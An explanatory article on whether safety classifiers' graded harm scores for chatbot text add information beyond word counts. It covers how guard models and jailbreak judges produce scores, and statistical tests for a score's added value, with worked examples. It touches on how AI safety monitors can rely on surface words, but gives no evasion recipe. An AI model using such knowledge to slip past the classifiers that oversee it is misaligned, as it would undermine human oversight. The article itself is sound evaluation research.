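# Whether safety classifiers' graded harm scores carry information beyond lexical surface features

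## What graded harm scores and lexical features are

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a text is harmful. Companies run these classifiers on users' messages to a chatbot, its answers, or both, and researchers use them to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Many classifiers give a graded harm score, which is a number or an ordered level for how harmful a text is or how likely it is to be harmful.

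Some words make harm difficult to score because they also appear in harmless text. A programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a program that has frozen. Microsoft's documentation for its content filters lists a guest's thank-you message, "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!", as an example of text at the "safe" level for violence. XSTest, a well-known test set, contains many similar prompts. A person who knows English understands that "kill" and "bomb" are harmless here, but a program that only looked up words would flag them. How much of a classifier's score could be predicted from the words alone, meaning which words and short sequences occur and how often, and how much depends on what the text means?

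### How the scores come about

A safety classifier built on a language model goes by the name of guard model, and the usual way to get a number out of one is to look at how likely it makes a particular answer. The ShieldGemma Team at Google (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, put each text into an instruction that contains one safety policy, on hate speech for example, and the question whether the text violates it. They trained the model to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". The score comes from the log likelihoods (LL) of those two tokens, a token being the unit of text that a language model handles:

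$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

Raising T or α pulls the score towards one half. The team set T to 1 and α to 0 in their experiments, so the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Each harm type has its own score, and the team uses the maximum for an overall verdict. A text with 0.7 for harassment and 0.7 for hate speech therefore gets the same overall score as one with 0.7 for harassment alone.

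The labels used to train ShieldGemma record only whether a text broke the policy, as decided by a majority of three raters. They don't distinguish serious violations from minor ones, so if ShieldGemma's score rises with severity, it does so as a by-product of training.

Other systems return ordered levels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model with three: safe, controversial and unsafe. The controversial level covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or differs between applications' rules. Human annotators supplied few examples of it, so the team used models to create the labels. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples to make one model strict and the other loose. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and texts on which the pair disagreed were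 labelled controversial. The report calls the three levels degrees of severity, but this method selects texts near the border between safe and unsafe, which is not quite the same as selecting moderately harmful ones.

Microsoft's filters define their levels by severity, with safe, low, medium and high for each of four harm categories. Microsoft's *Public Preview* of Azure AI Content Safety turned these levels into the numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6. The definitions depend heavily on context. A slur in a dictionary or a research paper belongs at "low", and so does "I hate you! You are so stupid." A bland sentence saying that old people should stay in nursing homes and not get jobs belongs at "medium". A count of offensive words would rank those last two in the opposite order. The definitions describe how text should be rated, but they don't show how often the classifier rates it that way.

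A language model can also work as a judge with a scoring sheet. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know how much a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a chatbot's refusals, really helps the person who uses it. Their judge model receives the forbidden question and the chatbot's answer, writes out its reasoning, and fills in three items: whether the chatbot refused (0 or 1), and how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a five-point scale that they then rescale to run from 0 to 1. The score is

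$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A non-refusing answer that gets four points for being specific (0.75) and three for being convincing (0.5) scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does a nonsensical answer that doesn't refuse. The scoring rubric seems to matter a good deal. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six evaluators on the same judge model and still found that their agreement with human labels differed substantially. StrongREJECT did well on both datasets.

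Finally, some scores are updated at each token while the chatbot is still producing its answer. *AERIC* (2026) computes such a score from three linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. One estimates whether harmful text is about to begin (f), one looks for signs of safe and supportive text (c), and one measures how far the activations have drifted from the prompt in the direction typical of unsafe answers (r). At each token, the monitor computes f − αc + βr, where α and β are weights, and smooths the result by mixing 30% of the new value with 70% of the running one. It raises a flag once the smoothed value reaches a threshold. The three probes together have only 387 trainable parameters. They don't take the text itself as input, but this is only weak evidence that the score goes beyond lexical features, because a model's activations encode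 which words are present as well as what the model has computed from them.

### What a score may mean

These numbers look alike and often run from 0 to 1, yet they can stand for three different things.

Some graded harm scores estimate the probability that a text breaks a policy. According to Google's *Safety settings* page for the Gemini API, its ratings measure probability and not severity. In the page's example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second sentence more severe. A related kind of score estimates the share of readers who would object. In the Civil Comments dataset, which Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) used to train toxicity classifiers in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, the label on each comment is the fraction of human raters who called it toxic or very toxic. A mildly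 rude comment that every rater calls toxic can therefore score higher than a vicious one that half the raters failed to understand.

The second meaning of a graded harm score is severity, or how bad the harm is if the text is harmful. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* page describes filters that assign separate probability and severity scores in every harm category.

The third is the classifier's confidence, a raw output that rises as the classifier gets closer to labelling a text "harmful" but need not match how often such texts are harmful. If the score were a probability, about 80 of every 100 texts that score 0.8 would be harmful. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, reproduces older OpenAI documentation that describes the scores as confidence, not to be interpreted as probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*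 (2026), the current model still returns a score for each category beside its yes-or-no flags.

Some users confuse confidence with severity. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks whether a score above 50% for sexual content means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. If the score measures the classifier's confidence, it could mean either.

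The distinction matters because a word count might work quite well for one of these tasks and badly for the other. The word "slashed" may well be a fair sign that a text is about violence, but it is a much poorer sign of whether anybody is in danger.

### What a threshold hides

A filter has to either allow or block a text, so somebody picks a threshold that turns the classifier's score into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose one classifier gives a crude joke 0.55 and a credible threat 0.97, and another gives the joke 0.97 and the threat 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers flag both texts, so their accuracy is identical. Only the scores show that the second classifier ranks the two texts in the wrong order.

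Moving the threshold can also change how good a classifier appears, even when it ranks texts in the same order. Qwen3Guard sorts texts into three levels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode treats "controversial" as unsafe, and its loose mode treats it as safe. The Qwen Team measured both modes with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that get flagged). Switching from strict to loose mode raised the largest model's F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on the Aegis dataset. The effects were opposite because the labels in the two datasets use different thresholds for harm.

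For this reason, a study that reports only verdicts provides little evidence about what information a graded score carries. For instance, when Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with OpenAI's moderation service, they used the service's flag, which performed poorly, but did not test its category scores.

### Lexical features and measures of order

Lexical surface features are properties that one can read off the word string without interpreting it. Three kinds come up again and again:

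- A keyword list flags any text that contains a listed word. With "kill" on the list, "kill the process" gets flagged.
- An n-gram is a sequence of n neighbouring words or characters. "Kill the process" contains two word 2-grams, "kill the" and "the process".
- TF-IDF weights each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is in the whole collection, commonly as count × ln(N/d), where N is the number of texts and d the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 texts, one "kill" that appears in 10 of them weighs about 4.6, while a "the" that appears in all of them weighs 0.

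Plain TF-IDF over single words ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. N-grams keep a little of the word order.

Two measures check whether scores put texts in the right order, and neither needs a threshold:

- AUROC is the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful text wins three of the four possible pairings, and the AUROC is 0.75.
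- Rank correlation (Spearman's version is the usual one) compares two complete orderings and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If people rank three texts A, B, C and a classifier ranks them A, C, B, it is 0.5.

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. *AERIC* reports an AUROC of 0.37 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on Harmful Advice, a benchmark where the harm lies in the recommendation rather than the wording. This means that harmless answers outscored harmful ones more often than not. On DiaSafety, a set of dialogues in which safety depends on context, the same model scored 0.49, which is about chance. These results fit the suspicion that ShieldGemma relies on alarming words. However, none of its six harm types is specifically about bad advice, so the model may have been scoring different kinds of harm from those the benchmarks test.

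AUROC measures only whether harmful texts score above harmless ones. Rank correlation is a stricter test when grades matter, and it can be applied to groups of texts as well as single ones. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 chatbot answers, then ranked 17 jailbreak methods by how harmful the resulting answers were. StrongREJECT's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.85. The ranking from a simple search for refusal phrases correlated at −0.39, but this reflects the limits of that search, which detects only whether the chatbot declined, more than the limits of word counts in general.

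### Where the worry comes from

The suspicion that classifiers react to words is older than chatbots. It began with toxicity classifiers for online comments, especially the Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit that news sites used for moderation and researchers used for measurement. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) is the usual reference for the finding that such models treat the mere mention of an identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim", as a sign of toxicity.

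The cause lay largely in the data. Garg, Masud and colleagues explain in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) that harmful posts make up no more than about 3% of tweets, so people who build datasets often search for them with keywords, which then correlate with the toxic label. Identity terms can correlate with the label even without a keyword search. In the Civil Comments data, Reichert and colleagues found that 14.9% of the comments that mention an identity were toxic, against 6.8% of the rest. A model that learns this association has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without making a text harmful. Reichert and colleagues' TF-IDF model reached an AUROC of 0.74, close to the 0.75 of a neural network that processes words in sequence, although that network used very coarse word representations.

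Zhou, Sap and colleagues measured the effect on 86,000 tweets in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021). The presence of a swear word correlated with the toxic label at 0.67, and a plain identity mention at only 0.04. They then trained RoBERTa-large, a strong language model at the time, to predict the labels. It classified 94.2% of the test tweets correctly, but it also flagged 64.7% of the non-toxic tweets that contained a swear word and 10.2% of those that mentioned an identity. Training designed to make the model ignore swear words reduced the 64.7% figure to about 44%, but it also reduced overall accuracy to just under 90%.

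Swear words did help to predict the labels, so a classifier that uses them is not simply making a mistake. But the annotators may also have been reacting to the words. Zhou and colleagues found tweets in the test set that looked mislabelled, including one in which a mildly vulgar word may have swayed the annotators. Where that happens, high agreement with human labels does not prove that a classifier detects meaning.

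Jigsaw plans to keep Perspective running until December 31, 2026, and to accept no new requests for access after February of that year (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who relied on it for measurement. The guard models that now do much of this work are far larger, but keywords are still used in their training. The Qwen Team chose keywords for each harm category and had language models write prompts around them. The team also added pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that looked similar on the surface, so that the model would not tie its labels to irrelevant wording. OpenAI still cautions developers in its *Moderation* guide that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag. This would be expected if the words of the refused topic were enough to trigger one, but a classifier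 that judged topics by their meaning might do the same.

Safety classifiers may mostly count keywords, or they may respond to meaning in context. If they mostly count keywords, a model given only word counts should come close to reproducing their scores, and a harmful request in bland words should score low. If they respond to meaning, their scores should improve predictions of harm based on word counts alone. The scores should also change when an edit keeps the keywords but changes the meaning, and stay roughly the same when a paraphrase changes only the words. A score could depend on both, for example if vocabulary determines whether a text lands in the upper half of the scale and context determines where in that half.

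## How to measure what a score adds to the words

A comparison between a safety classifier and a word-counting model can answer several questions, and studies often run them together:

1. Can the words predict the human label?
2. Can the words predict the classifier's score?
3. Does the score help to predict the label once a model already has the words?
4. Does the score change when only the words change?

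The third question, about incremental information, is closest to what people want to know when they ask whether a score is "just keywords". The other three are easier to answer, but their answers don't settle the third.

### What each answer implies

Researchers train a lexical baseline on the human labels to find out whether words predict them. The result describes the dataset, because the safety classifier isn't involved. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish, reports that a logistic regression on TF-IDF features scored 0.868 on validation data, averaged over the harm categories, against 0.911 for a fine-tuned language model. The paper calls the task largely lexical, which may well be true of those labels. But these scores don't show that the language model reaches 0.911 by counting words, since two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

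*Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) predicts the intensity of tropical cyclones from what forecasters write about them. A TF-IDF model accounted for 41% of the variance in wind at 24 hours, and neural models accounted for 50% on average. According to the paper, this shows that words are useful for the prediction, but it doesn't measure how much of the information is lexical and how much is semantic.

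A negative result would be more informative. If a good lexical baseline can't predict the labels but the classifier can, the classifier must be using something the baseline lacks.

To test whether words predict the score, researchers train the same kind of baseline on the classifier's outputs instead of the human labels. If the baseline predicts the scores well, a simple word-counting model could replace the classifier on similar texts. But it would also predict the scores of a classifier that judged meaning perfectly if nearly all the harmful texts in the collection contained threats or slurs. If the baseline fails, the scores vary for some reason other than its word features, which could be meaning but also text length, layout or noise.

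Measuring incremental information avoids part of this problem, because noise in a score can't help predict the label. A score that improves the prediction carries information about harm that the baseline lacks, but that information may not reflect the prompt's meaning. For example, if the harmful prompts in a dataset tend to be long and the baseline's features leave out length, a score that only rose with length would pass the test.

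The same kind of test can compare two safety monitors. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that recognise conversations in which a lot is at stake. A TF-IDF classifier did significantly worse than the paper's attention-based probe when each was used alone. The paper also reports results for probes combined with language-model classifiers, and many of these combinations did better than either part alone. This suggests that the probes and language-model classifiers pick up partly different information, which their separate performances couldn't have shown.

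An experiment is needed to show whether wording affects a score, because correlations alone can't establish cause and effect. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should have no bearing on the label, so the prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes roughly the smallest change that flips the true label, so the prediction should flip too. If replacing a word with a synonym changes the score, then the wording affects it. But the experiment doesn't measure how much this effect matters for the texts people actually send. A rare word might change a classifier's score too much, and the classifier could still rank nearly all real texts correctly.

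### Why subtracting two accuracies misleads

Many papers report the classifier's accuracy, the baseline's accuracy and the gap between them, but that gap doesn't measure what the score adds to the words.

A classifier's score can add information to a lexical baseline even when the classifier is less accurate than the baseline. Suppose half of 1,000 invented prompts are harmful. Vocabulary is enough to classify 900 of them correctly. The other 100 contain an ambiguous word like "kill", and half of these are harmful. A lexical baseline gets the 900 right and guesses on the 100, so its accuracy is 95%. A classifier that separates the 100 ambiguous prompts perfectly but gives all the others a score of 0.5 gets 100 right and guesses on 900, so its accuracy is 55%. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the classifier's gives −40 points, which misses the score's contribution. A model using both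 the words and the score would get all 1,000 right, a gain of five points over the baseline that comes entirely from the ambiguous prompts.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) met this problem in *Conditional probing*, a study of what language models encode about grammar. They consider a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Most words are unambiguous, so this representation predicts parts of speech worse than the word alone does, and subtraction would give a negative result.

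Their remedy is to train two models. One receives only the baseline features, with zeros in the place of the representation. The other receives the baseline features and the representation side by side. The difference between their performances is what the representation adds, and it suffers no penalty for lacking what the baseline already has. With Y for the harm label, B for the lexical baseline and S for the score, the quantity they estimate is

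$$I(S \to Y \mid B) = H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid B, S)$$

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. In the invented collection, the words leave two equally likely labels for one prompt in ten, so H(Y|B) is 0.1 bits per prompt. The words and score together leave no uncertainty, so the score adds 0.1 bits. Subtracting the 0.9 bits that the words supply from the 0.1 bits that the score supplies on its own would give −0.8.

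Nobody knows the true entropies in real data. Researchers estimate them by training a model and checking how much probability it gives to the correct labels of new texts. For this purpose Hewitt and colleagues use a notion of entropy that depends on a family of models V, for example all linear ones:

$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right]$$

Here R is the model's input, f[R](Y) is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and the formula uses the best model in the family.

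The restriction to a family of models is needed because Shannon's original theory of information puts no limit on computation. Under that theory, an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the plain one. Similarly, a harm score would add nothing to the full text, because a model with unlimited computing power could compute the score itself. The score would also add almost nothing to word counts. Unless a text is very short, its word counts come close to identifying it in a finite collection, and an unlimited model could use them to look up the full text. How much a score adds therefore depends on the family. It may add a lot to what a linear model can extract from word counts, but much less to what a large network can.

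In theory, subtraction can't overstate what the score adds, because a model with both inputs could give the words no weight and so should do at least as well as the score alone. If the two models in *Baszta* were equally well tuned, the gap of about four points between them would be a lower bound on what the language model's output adds to the TF-IDF features.

Estimates from real data follow this rule only roughly. Hewitt and colleagues studied ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers above its plain word vectors. For parts of speech, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the lower contextual layer and 0.16 for the upper. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so the upper layer had lost much less than it seemed from subtraction. For sentiment in the lower layer, conditional probing gave 0.17 bits and subtraction gave 0.18. The conditional figure shouldn't be smaller, so this is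 presumably estimation error, and differences of a hundredth of a bit are best ignored.

### Partial correlation and nested regression

For graded scores and graded labels there is a simpler tool, which needs only three correlations. Let B now be a single number, the harm that the lexical baseline predicts for a text. Nested regression predicts the label from B alone, then from B and S together, and compares R², the share of the label's variance that each regression accounts for. With B alone, R² is the square of the correlation between words and label. With both predictors it is

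$$R^2_{BS} = \frac{r_{SY}^2 + r_{BY}^2 - 2\,r_{SY}\,r_{BY}\,r_{SB}}{1 - r_{SB}^2}$$

The partial correlation expresses the same thing on another scale. It takes the score and removes whatever B predicts of it, does the same to the label, and correlates the two remainders:

$$r_{SY \cdot B} = \frac{r_{SY} - r_{BY}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{BY}^2)(1 - r_{SB}^2)}}$$

In an invented example, a score correlates with the label at 0.70 and with the lexical baseline at 0.80, and the baseline correlates with the label at 0.60. If the score were related to harm only through the words, it would correlate with the label at 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. The actual correlation is 0.22 higher. Dividing 0.22 by √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 gives a partial correlation of about 0.46, and adding the score to the baseline raises R² from 0.36 to 0.49.

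If the correlation between score and label is lowered to 0.50, it is only 0.02 above the 0.48 that the words alone would produce, so the partial correlation falls to about 0.04 and R² hardly changes. This score is nearly useless to anyone who has the word counts, even though many people would call a correlation of 0.50 with human judgement respectable.

A further variant shows how much depends on the overlap between score and words:

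| Score–label | Words–label | Score–words | R² of score minus R² of words | Gain in R² when the score joins the words | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

Of the two scores that correlate with the label at 0.50, the one that overlaps little with the words adds 0.15 to R², and the other adds practically nothing. Subtracting the words' R² from each score's own R² gives the same result for both.

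The table also shows why measuring how well the words predict the score isn't enough. When the score–words correlation is 0.80, the words account for 64% of the variance in the score. The other 36% carries information about harm when the score–label correlation is 0.70, but almost none when it is 0.50.

If the three quantities follow a joint normal distribution, a partial correlation can be converted to bits. The score adds −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of information, where r is the partial correlation. With a partial correlation of 0.46, the score adds about 0.17 bits to the 0.32 that the words supply.

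Real harm labels often come in three or four ordered levels, and the step from "low" to "medium" may differ in size from the step from "medium" to "high". Researchers therefore tend to replace the values with ranks and compute a partial Spearman correlation. For yes-or-no labels, the estimate in bits is more suitable. In either case, the comparison should use texts that were not used to fit the models, because adding a predictor never lowers R² on the texts used to fit the regression, even if the predictor consists of random numbers.

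### A case from medicine

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, applied most of these tests to a graded label unrelated to safety. The dataset has 20,611 short medical claims, each graded on a four-level scale from high to very low for the strength of the evidence behind it. Tayebi Arasteh ran the claims through 22 language models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and trained a linear probe on each model's activations to predict the grade. The probe's output served as the graded score, and a TF-IDF classifier over word and character n-grams served as the lexical baseline. The test set had 3,093 claims.

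The probes' scores had a median rank correlation of 0.372 with the true grade. To check for surface effects, Tayebi Arasteh first controlled for three simple features: the length of the claim, its density of hedging words and how common its words are. This barely changed the result, giving a partial correlation of 0.379. After control for the TF-IDF score, however, the partial correlation was only 0.114. A researcher who used only the first control could have reported that the models' internal signal goes beyond surface features.

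The TF-IDF baseline was also better in absolute terms, with an AUROC of 0.789 against a median of 0.718 for the probes. Tayebi Arasteh then formed pairs of claims with different grades and sorted the pairs by how similar their wording was. If the probes had picked up more than vocabulary, they should have done better than the baseline on similarly worded pairs. But the baseline put more pairs in the right order at every level of similarity, by 8 to 9 percentage points. Nearly identical claims with different grades would have been the best test, but the collection contained almost none.

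When Tayebi Arasteh combined the activations with the lexical score in one classifier, the AUROC was 0.056 lower than with the lexical score alone, and none of the 22 models gained. Adding activations can't remove the information in the words, since an ideal classifier would ignore activations that didn't help. The AUROC probably fell because it is hard to fit a classifier to a long vector of activations with only about 14,000 training claims. So the result doesn't prove that the activations add nothing.

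The paper also reports that the remaining correlation of 0.114 was not significant in any of the 22 models. This is hard to reconcile with a test set of 3,093 claims, where any correlation above roughly 0.04 would normally be significant. The remaining correlation may well be real, but it is small and explains about 1% of the variance in the ranks.

The finding may not generalise to other collections of claims. Nearly all the claims graded "very low" came from one database of clinical trials, and most of those with high grades came from other sources with a different style, so a word-counting model could do well by recognising the source. The probes seem to have relied on similar cues, because their AUROC was 0.52, about chance, when Tayebi Arasteh trained them on two of the three grading systems and tested them on the third. The study therefore shows that the probes add little to the words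 in this collection, but not what they would add in one where wording is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. A safety dataset that took its harmful prompts from one source and its harmless ones from another would have the same weakness.

A judge model outputs a grade instead of having it read from its activations, and that grade may be uninformative. When prompted for the grade, the models were right in a median of 22.2% of cases, while guessing would give 25%. The grades they output had no useful correlation with the true ones, so they contained no signal for a lexical control to remove.

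### What a noisy baseline leaves behind

The TF-IDF control in the medical study was much stricter than the three simple features, and a better baseline might have reduced the remainder further. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this general problem with a simulation of 120 summer days on which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths correlate at 0.49. Heat increases both, so controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. If researchers instead control for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40 (40% of the variance in the ratings reflects the real temperature), the partial correlation is still 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings left a spurious but statistically significant correlation 92% of the time.

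A lexical baseline learns its word weights from a limited number of labelled texts, and it may leave out word pairs or unusual spellings. Any lexical information it misses stays in the part of the harm score that the baseline doesn't explain, where it looks like information beyond the words.

This objection matters when someone concludes that a score improves on the words themselves. A developer who only wants to know whether the score improves on one particular TF-IDF model can ignore noise in that model and measure the gain on new texts.

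When the control for wording is imperfect, a larger sample produces more false alarms because the test has more power to detect whatever the control failed to remove. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, with 3,000 observations and a reliability of 0.80, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 16% of the time. With 30,000 observations and the same reliability, the rate is 25%, even though that calculation assumes weaker correlations. In safety datasets with tens of thousands of texts, a significant partial correlation is therefore weak evidence that the score adds information beyond the words, and the size of the correlation matters more.

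Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build measurement error into the calculation. Where nobody can estimate the reliability, they suggest repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values. This is easy to do for the example with correlations of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80. If only the baseline is noisy and its reliability is α, the corrected partial correlation is

$$\frac{r_{SY} - r_{BY}\,r_{SB}/\alpha}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{BY}^2/\alpha)(1 - r_{SB}^2/\alpha)}}$$

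| Assumed reliability of the lexical baseline | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 |

If the baseline's reliability is about 0.69, nothing remains of the 0.46. Psychologists conventionally accept a reliability of 0.70 or 0.80, so the apparently solid 0.46 depends on assuming that the baseline is considerably more reliable than that.

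Training the baseline on two separate halves of the data and checking how well the two versions agree could give a rough estimate of α, but this only measures noise from the choice of training texts. If the baseline ignores word pairs, both versions ignore them and may agree almost perfectly. The formula also assumes random error, and the error from ignoring word pairs is not random. A strong baseline, with n-grams and careful tuning, is better protection.

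### When words are fair evidence

A score can add little to the words and still be accurate, because words are often legitimate evidence of harm. If a classifier and a word-counting model both detect a threat from its wording, a nested regression credits the words with all of the detection, and the score adds nothing even though it is correct. Where annotators mistook swearing for harm, the lexical baseline also gets credit for matching their errors.

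Researchers disagree on how to distinguish words that are fair evidence from words that are shortcuts. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position, that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in a task that calls for language understanding. "Amazing" occurs mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent speaker knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and wouldn't judge a review by this word alone. An ideal dataset would therefore have a uniform p(y|xᵢ) for every word xᵢ. With two labels, half of the reviews that contain "amazing" would be positive.

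Gardner and colleagues also explain why real datasets depart from this ideal. In their model, a person collecting reviews discards a negative one that contains "amazing" with probability r. The share of positive reviews among those containing the word then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't remove the bias, but it makes smaller biases detectable. Their test measures how far the observed share is from one half, in units of the standard error √(0.25/n), where n is the number of times the word occurs. At a cut-off of five standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artefact if it goes with one label more than 75% of the time. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, the threshold is 52.5%.

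By this standard, nearly every dataset is full of artefacts. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) gives examples from two. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may contradict the other, words like "nobody" and "not" predict a contradiction. In a hate-speech dataset, slurs predict hate speech. Both count as artefacts on the strict view, although most people would say that a slur is part of what makes a text hateful.

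Gardner and colleagues concede that a system built only to classify reviews accurately is right to use the word "amazing". They are concerned with tests of understanding, where a system can get the answer from such a word alone.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the definition groups together different kinds of correlation. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" then predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" in a given sentence doesn't make the sentence less positive. "Delicious" also predicts the label, and replacing it with "disappointing" changes the sentiment. Only "pizza" is a troubling shortcut, because its correlation with the label will weaken or disappear when the reviewers' tastes change.

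A word can affect a label without predicting it, as well as the reverse. If writers negated exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones, "delicious" would appear equally often in positive and negative sentences and predict nothing. Swapping it for "disappointing" would still flip the sentiment of every sentence. Eisenstein concludes that statistics on words and labels can't identify the harmful shortcuts by themselves, and that doing so requires knowledge of the subject.

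For toxicity, that knowledge doesn't seem hard to get. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, call a word genuine if it would help to determine the label, all else being equal, and spurious otherwise. Names of ethnic groups are spurious in this sense. Two annotators sorted words from film reviews, product reviews and toxicity data this way. They agreed on about 96% of the words and disagreed mainly over slang and abbreviations. A classifier trained on 200 to 300 sorted words could tell genuine from spurious words with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.82.

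Dividing words into genuine and spurious leaves out words like "not", which matters in almost every sentence it appears in but doesn't determine the label by itself. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, handle such words with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word replaced this one. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce this label. A film director's name scores low on both and is irrelevant. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, so even an ideal model has to use it along with the rest of the sentence. Many words in safety data are probably similar, such as "kill", which may be necessary but not sufficient for a threat.

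The accounts of Eisenstein and of Joshi and colleagues are more useful for judging harm scores, because a filter has to rank real texts and would rank them worse if it ignored slurs. But Gardner and colleagues are right that if words alone predict a dataset's labels, good performance on it can't show that a classifier does more than use those words, even if the words are legitimate evidence of harm. A partial correlation doesn't resolve this, since it removes the contributions of slurs and group names alike.

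Edited texts can separate the two, but testing whether a model relies on a necessary word alone requires keeping the word while changing the label, which means changing something else in the text. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem with sentence pairs that share most of their words although one sentence doesn't follow from the other. RoBERTa-large classified 93.6% of such pairs correctly when they came from an ordinary dataset, but only 56.2% when they came from a set designed to expose reliance on shared words. The designed set also contained rarer grammatical constructions, so unfamiliar grammar, rather than reliance on shared words, may explain some of the failures.

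## How to build a fair lexical baseline

On the Civil Comments data, Reichert and colleagues' TF-IDF model nearly matched their neural network in AUROC. But their Naive Bayes model, trained on about 361,000 comments, detected only around 5% of the toxic comments in its test set. The contrast is partly due to the measures, since detection rate depends on a threshold and AUROC doesn't. Still, someone who had tried only Naive Bayes could have concluded that words carry little information about toxicity and that almost any classifier captures more than word choice.

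### From keyword lists to word weights

The weakest baseline is a keyword list, which only gives a yes or no. Its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{hit rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{2}$$

A phrase that occurs in 5.4% of harmful texts and in no harmless ones therefore scores only 0.527. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports the same value for one fixed phrase on a file of jailbreaks, where 86 of the 1,579 positive rows contained it. A result for a single phrase is very weak evidence about words in general.

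Adding a hand-written list can weaken a stronger baseline. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, put a filter of fixed text patterns in front of a word-based jailbreak detector and let the filter classify about 18% of the prompts on its own. F1 fell from 0.968 to 0.909. Giving the matches to a trained model as extra features is safer.

The usual baseline is logistic regression on TF-IDF features for single words and word 2-grams. It learns one weight w for each feature and adds them up:

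$$\text{score} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)$$

Here xⱼ is the TF-IDF value of feature j, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, uses linear models of this kind because anyone can inspect the weights. The model's main weakness is that it can't generalise from one word to another. If "pistol" occurs in the training texts and "revolver" doesn't, "revolver" contributes nothing to the score.

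Small decisions about the features matter too. Many programs discard very common words before counting. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), which predicts the severity of software vulnerabilities from short descriptions, keeps them because "not" and "without" can change a description's meaning. The paper also uses ridge regression for numeric severity scores. This method adds up weighted features in the same way and penalizes large weights, but it predicts a number, so it suits graded harm labels.

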